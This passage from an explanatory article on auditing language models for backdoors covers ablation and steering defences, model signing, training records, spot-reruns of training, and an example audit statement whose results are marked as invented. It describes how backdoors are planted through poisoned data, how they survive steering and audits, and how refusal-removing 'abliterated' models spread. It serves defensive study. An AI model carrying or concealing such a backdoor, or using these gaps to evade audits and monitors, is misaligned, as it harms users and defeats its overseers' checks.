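The Gemma and Llama scores show no loss. The Qwen scores are uninformative because guessing among the four options would score 25%. Something probably went wrong with the models or the test. The table also omits Qwen3-8B, the model with the most detailed results. It compares ablation with ordinary training on the same poisoned data, not with the original model. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model learned the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

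When fine-tuning the Gemma models with ablation, the researchers used a tenth of their usual learning rate. If the ordinary fine-tunes used the usual rate, slower learning may explain some of the protection.

This method helps a developer who has to train on data from an untrusted source, but it can't repair a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. For that case, Antipov describes a technique that removes suspicious directions from a finished LoRA fine-tune without retraining it. The technique reportedly cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. It also reportedly preserved the original model's abilities and the skills added by fine-tuning, though the article doesn't give scores for either.

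### Steering a finished model

An auditor can also leave the weights unchanged and steer the model while it runs. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They built a steering direction without using the trigger, from the six questions in Anthropic's study of probes for sleeper agents. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build it.

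Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar with their own version of the probe. Steering against its direction reduced the success of the jailbreak backdoor by 44%, but of the backdoors that cause refusals and misjudged reviews by 4% or less. Steering towards it made the model misjudge reviews every time, without any trigger. Evidently, a direction can produce a bad behaviour even if the backdoor doesn't depend on it, and blocking that direction then leaves the backdoor working.

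Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, which is a reason for caution about the MMLU scores above. Before using a repaired model, an auditor should compare its written answers with the original model's on the tasks it will perform.

### What a signature proves

Instead of changing the weights, the auditor can try to establish where they came from. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct two different files that have the same one. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the publisher lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest m. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key:

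m = (path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₖ, H(fileₖ))

s = Sign(private key, m)

The auditor recomputes the hashes and uses the matching public key to check the signature s. If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. This rules out later tampering by a hosting site or by anyone who intercepted the download.

A signature does not show that the weights were clean when the publisher signed them, so it can't protect anyone from a malicious supplier. If Gaperon's developers signed their models, the signatures would be valid and the Latin triggers would still work.

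The auditor also has to know whose key it is. *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how Sigstore's software checks a signature against the signer's claimed identity. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the project also accepts self-signed certificates. Anyone can create one under any name, so the auditor must get the certificate from the publisher through a channel that an attacker couldn't have tampered with.

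OpenSSF's signing specification is the most concrete current guidance. Under it, publishers sign the complete set of model files and users verify them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way for organisations to check that the models they build, deploy or use are authentic and unaltered. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The software is still at an early stage, since Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is labelled "alpha".

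Many fine-tuned models fall outside this system. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and the original developer's signature doesn't match the altered weights. An auditor can still compare the altered model with a signed copy of the original.

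Repairing a model also invalidates its signature. The auditor should keep the original files because they may contain evidence that repair would destroy. The auditor should then repeat the tests on the repaired model and sign it separately.

### Records of the training

An auditor needs records of the training data, the code and each stage of training to find out how the weights were produced. Google (2025) said that it hoped to extend its signing project to datasets, and then to tamper-proof records that people and machines can read. Sharif has since proposed a chain of signed records from the training data to each of the model's outputs, but this is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an agreed standard. Sharif notes that the existing formats CycloneDX and SPDX can document a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

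A signed record of a dataset proves that the signer vouched for that exact list of files. If someone later discovers a poisoned web page, an investigator can check whether it was on the list. But a dishonest developer can leave poisoned files off the list before signing it, and even an honest developer can unknowingly sign a list that includes 250 poisoned documents.

Inspecting the listed data may not solve the problem either. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes earlier work in which models trained on another model's answers could pick up unwanted traits, such as political censorship, even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed them. However, Rosser and colleagues identified a planted trait in a controlled test, so complete records may become more useful as such methods improve.

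### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can test a training record by repeating some of the work. Suppose the developer divided training into 1,000 segments, saved the weights after each one, and published hashes of the weights and data in advance. The auditor picks k segments at random, reruns them from the saved weights, and checks that the results match. If the developer secretly altered b segments, the chance of missing all of them is about

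(1 − k/1000)ᵇ

| Altered segments | Chance of missing them after rerunning 30 | Chance of missing them after rerunning 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 74% | 3% |
| 100 | 4% | Almost none |

Random checks are therefore good at exposing a largely false record but poor at finding one brief act of tampering. Bouger and colleagues needed only 50 training steps to plant their backdoors, which could easily fit in one segment. The auditor can quickly check that each segment starts from the exact weights the previous one ended with by comparing hashes. But rerunning a segment seldom gives exactly the same result, because processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor has to allow some discrepancy, and a small edit might fit within it.

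For the segments tested, a successful rerun proves that the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights within that margin. If the data is poisoned, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor.

Rerunning is much more useful for a small fine-tune, which may take only a few hours. The auditor can repeat all of it, starting from a base model they trust and using data they have examined. It then makes sense to use the auditor's copy and discard the supplier's, along with any secret change the supplier made to the weights.

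### An example of an audit statement

Suppose a hospital downloads an eight-billion-parameter model that a small company fine-tuned to summarise clinical notes. The company names the base model and signs its weights, but doesn't release the training data. The auditors might write the following statement, whose results are all invented for this example.

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Files | This statement applies only to files with the attached hashes. The company's signature is valid, and the base model matches its developer's signature. |
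| Access | We had the weights and activations of both models. We had no training data, training records or intermediate weights. |
| Ordinary use | We ran the model on one million notes drawn at random from the hospital's records, and our automatic checker flagged no harmful summaries. With 95% confidence, the rate of errors that the checker can recognise is below three in a million on such notes. |
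| Comparison with the base model | The largest changes in weights and activations concerned medical terms and the format of summaries. We found no change that the stated purpose could not explain. |
| Blind test of our methods | A separate team planted 20 backdoors in copies of the model. Without knowing the triggers or behaviours, we found 17. For backdoors of these kinds, our true miss rate could be as high as 34%. |
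| Attackers covered | We tested for changes to the files after signing, and for a supplier or data poisoner who used methods like those in our blind test and did not try to evade our checks. |
| Attackers not covered | We did not test for a supplier who knew our methods and designed a backdoor to evade them. Our comparison cannot reveal tampering that the base model already contained. |
| What remains possible | The model may respond to a rare trigger that our prompts did not contain. It may also have a bias too slight for our checker to notice. |
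| Validity | Any change to the weights, the software or the intended use requires new tests. |

The hospital learns the most about the quality of the audit from the blind test, because the test measures how well the whole procedure works, including the auditors' judgement. It costs more than the other checks, and 20 backdoors give only a rough estimate. But without it, the hospital could not know whether these auditors usually find what they look for. The backdoors should vary in strength and in how the team planted them, because otherwise auditors who found only the obvious ones could report a misleadingly high score.

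The auditors could make a stronger claim about the model's software. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes backdoors in a model's structure that let one user steal or alter other users' requests when the system processes them at the same time. Its defence analyses the model's graph of operations and can prove that no user's input affects another user's answer. A scan of models on Hugging Face found more than 200 with unintended leaks of this kind. For the hospital, such a proof would rule out one patient's notes leaking into another's summary by this route, but not a backdoor in the weights.

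The hospital could also monitor the model in use. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a method that pinpoints and monitors behaviours introduced by fine-tuning. It requires a known base model but not the fine-tuning data. The method could catch a trigger that never appeared in the audit, if the backdoor came from fine-tuning. To limit the damage from anything the monitor misses, the hospital could deny the model access to prescriptions and have a clinician check each summary against the original notes.
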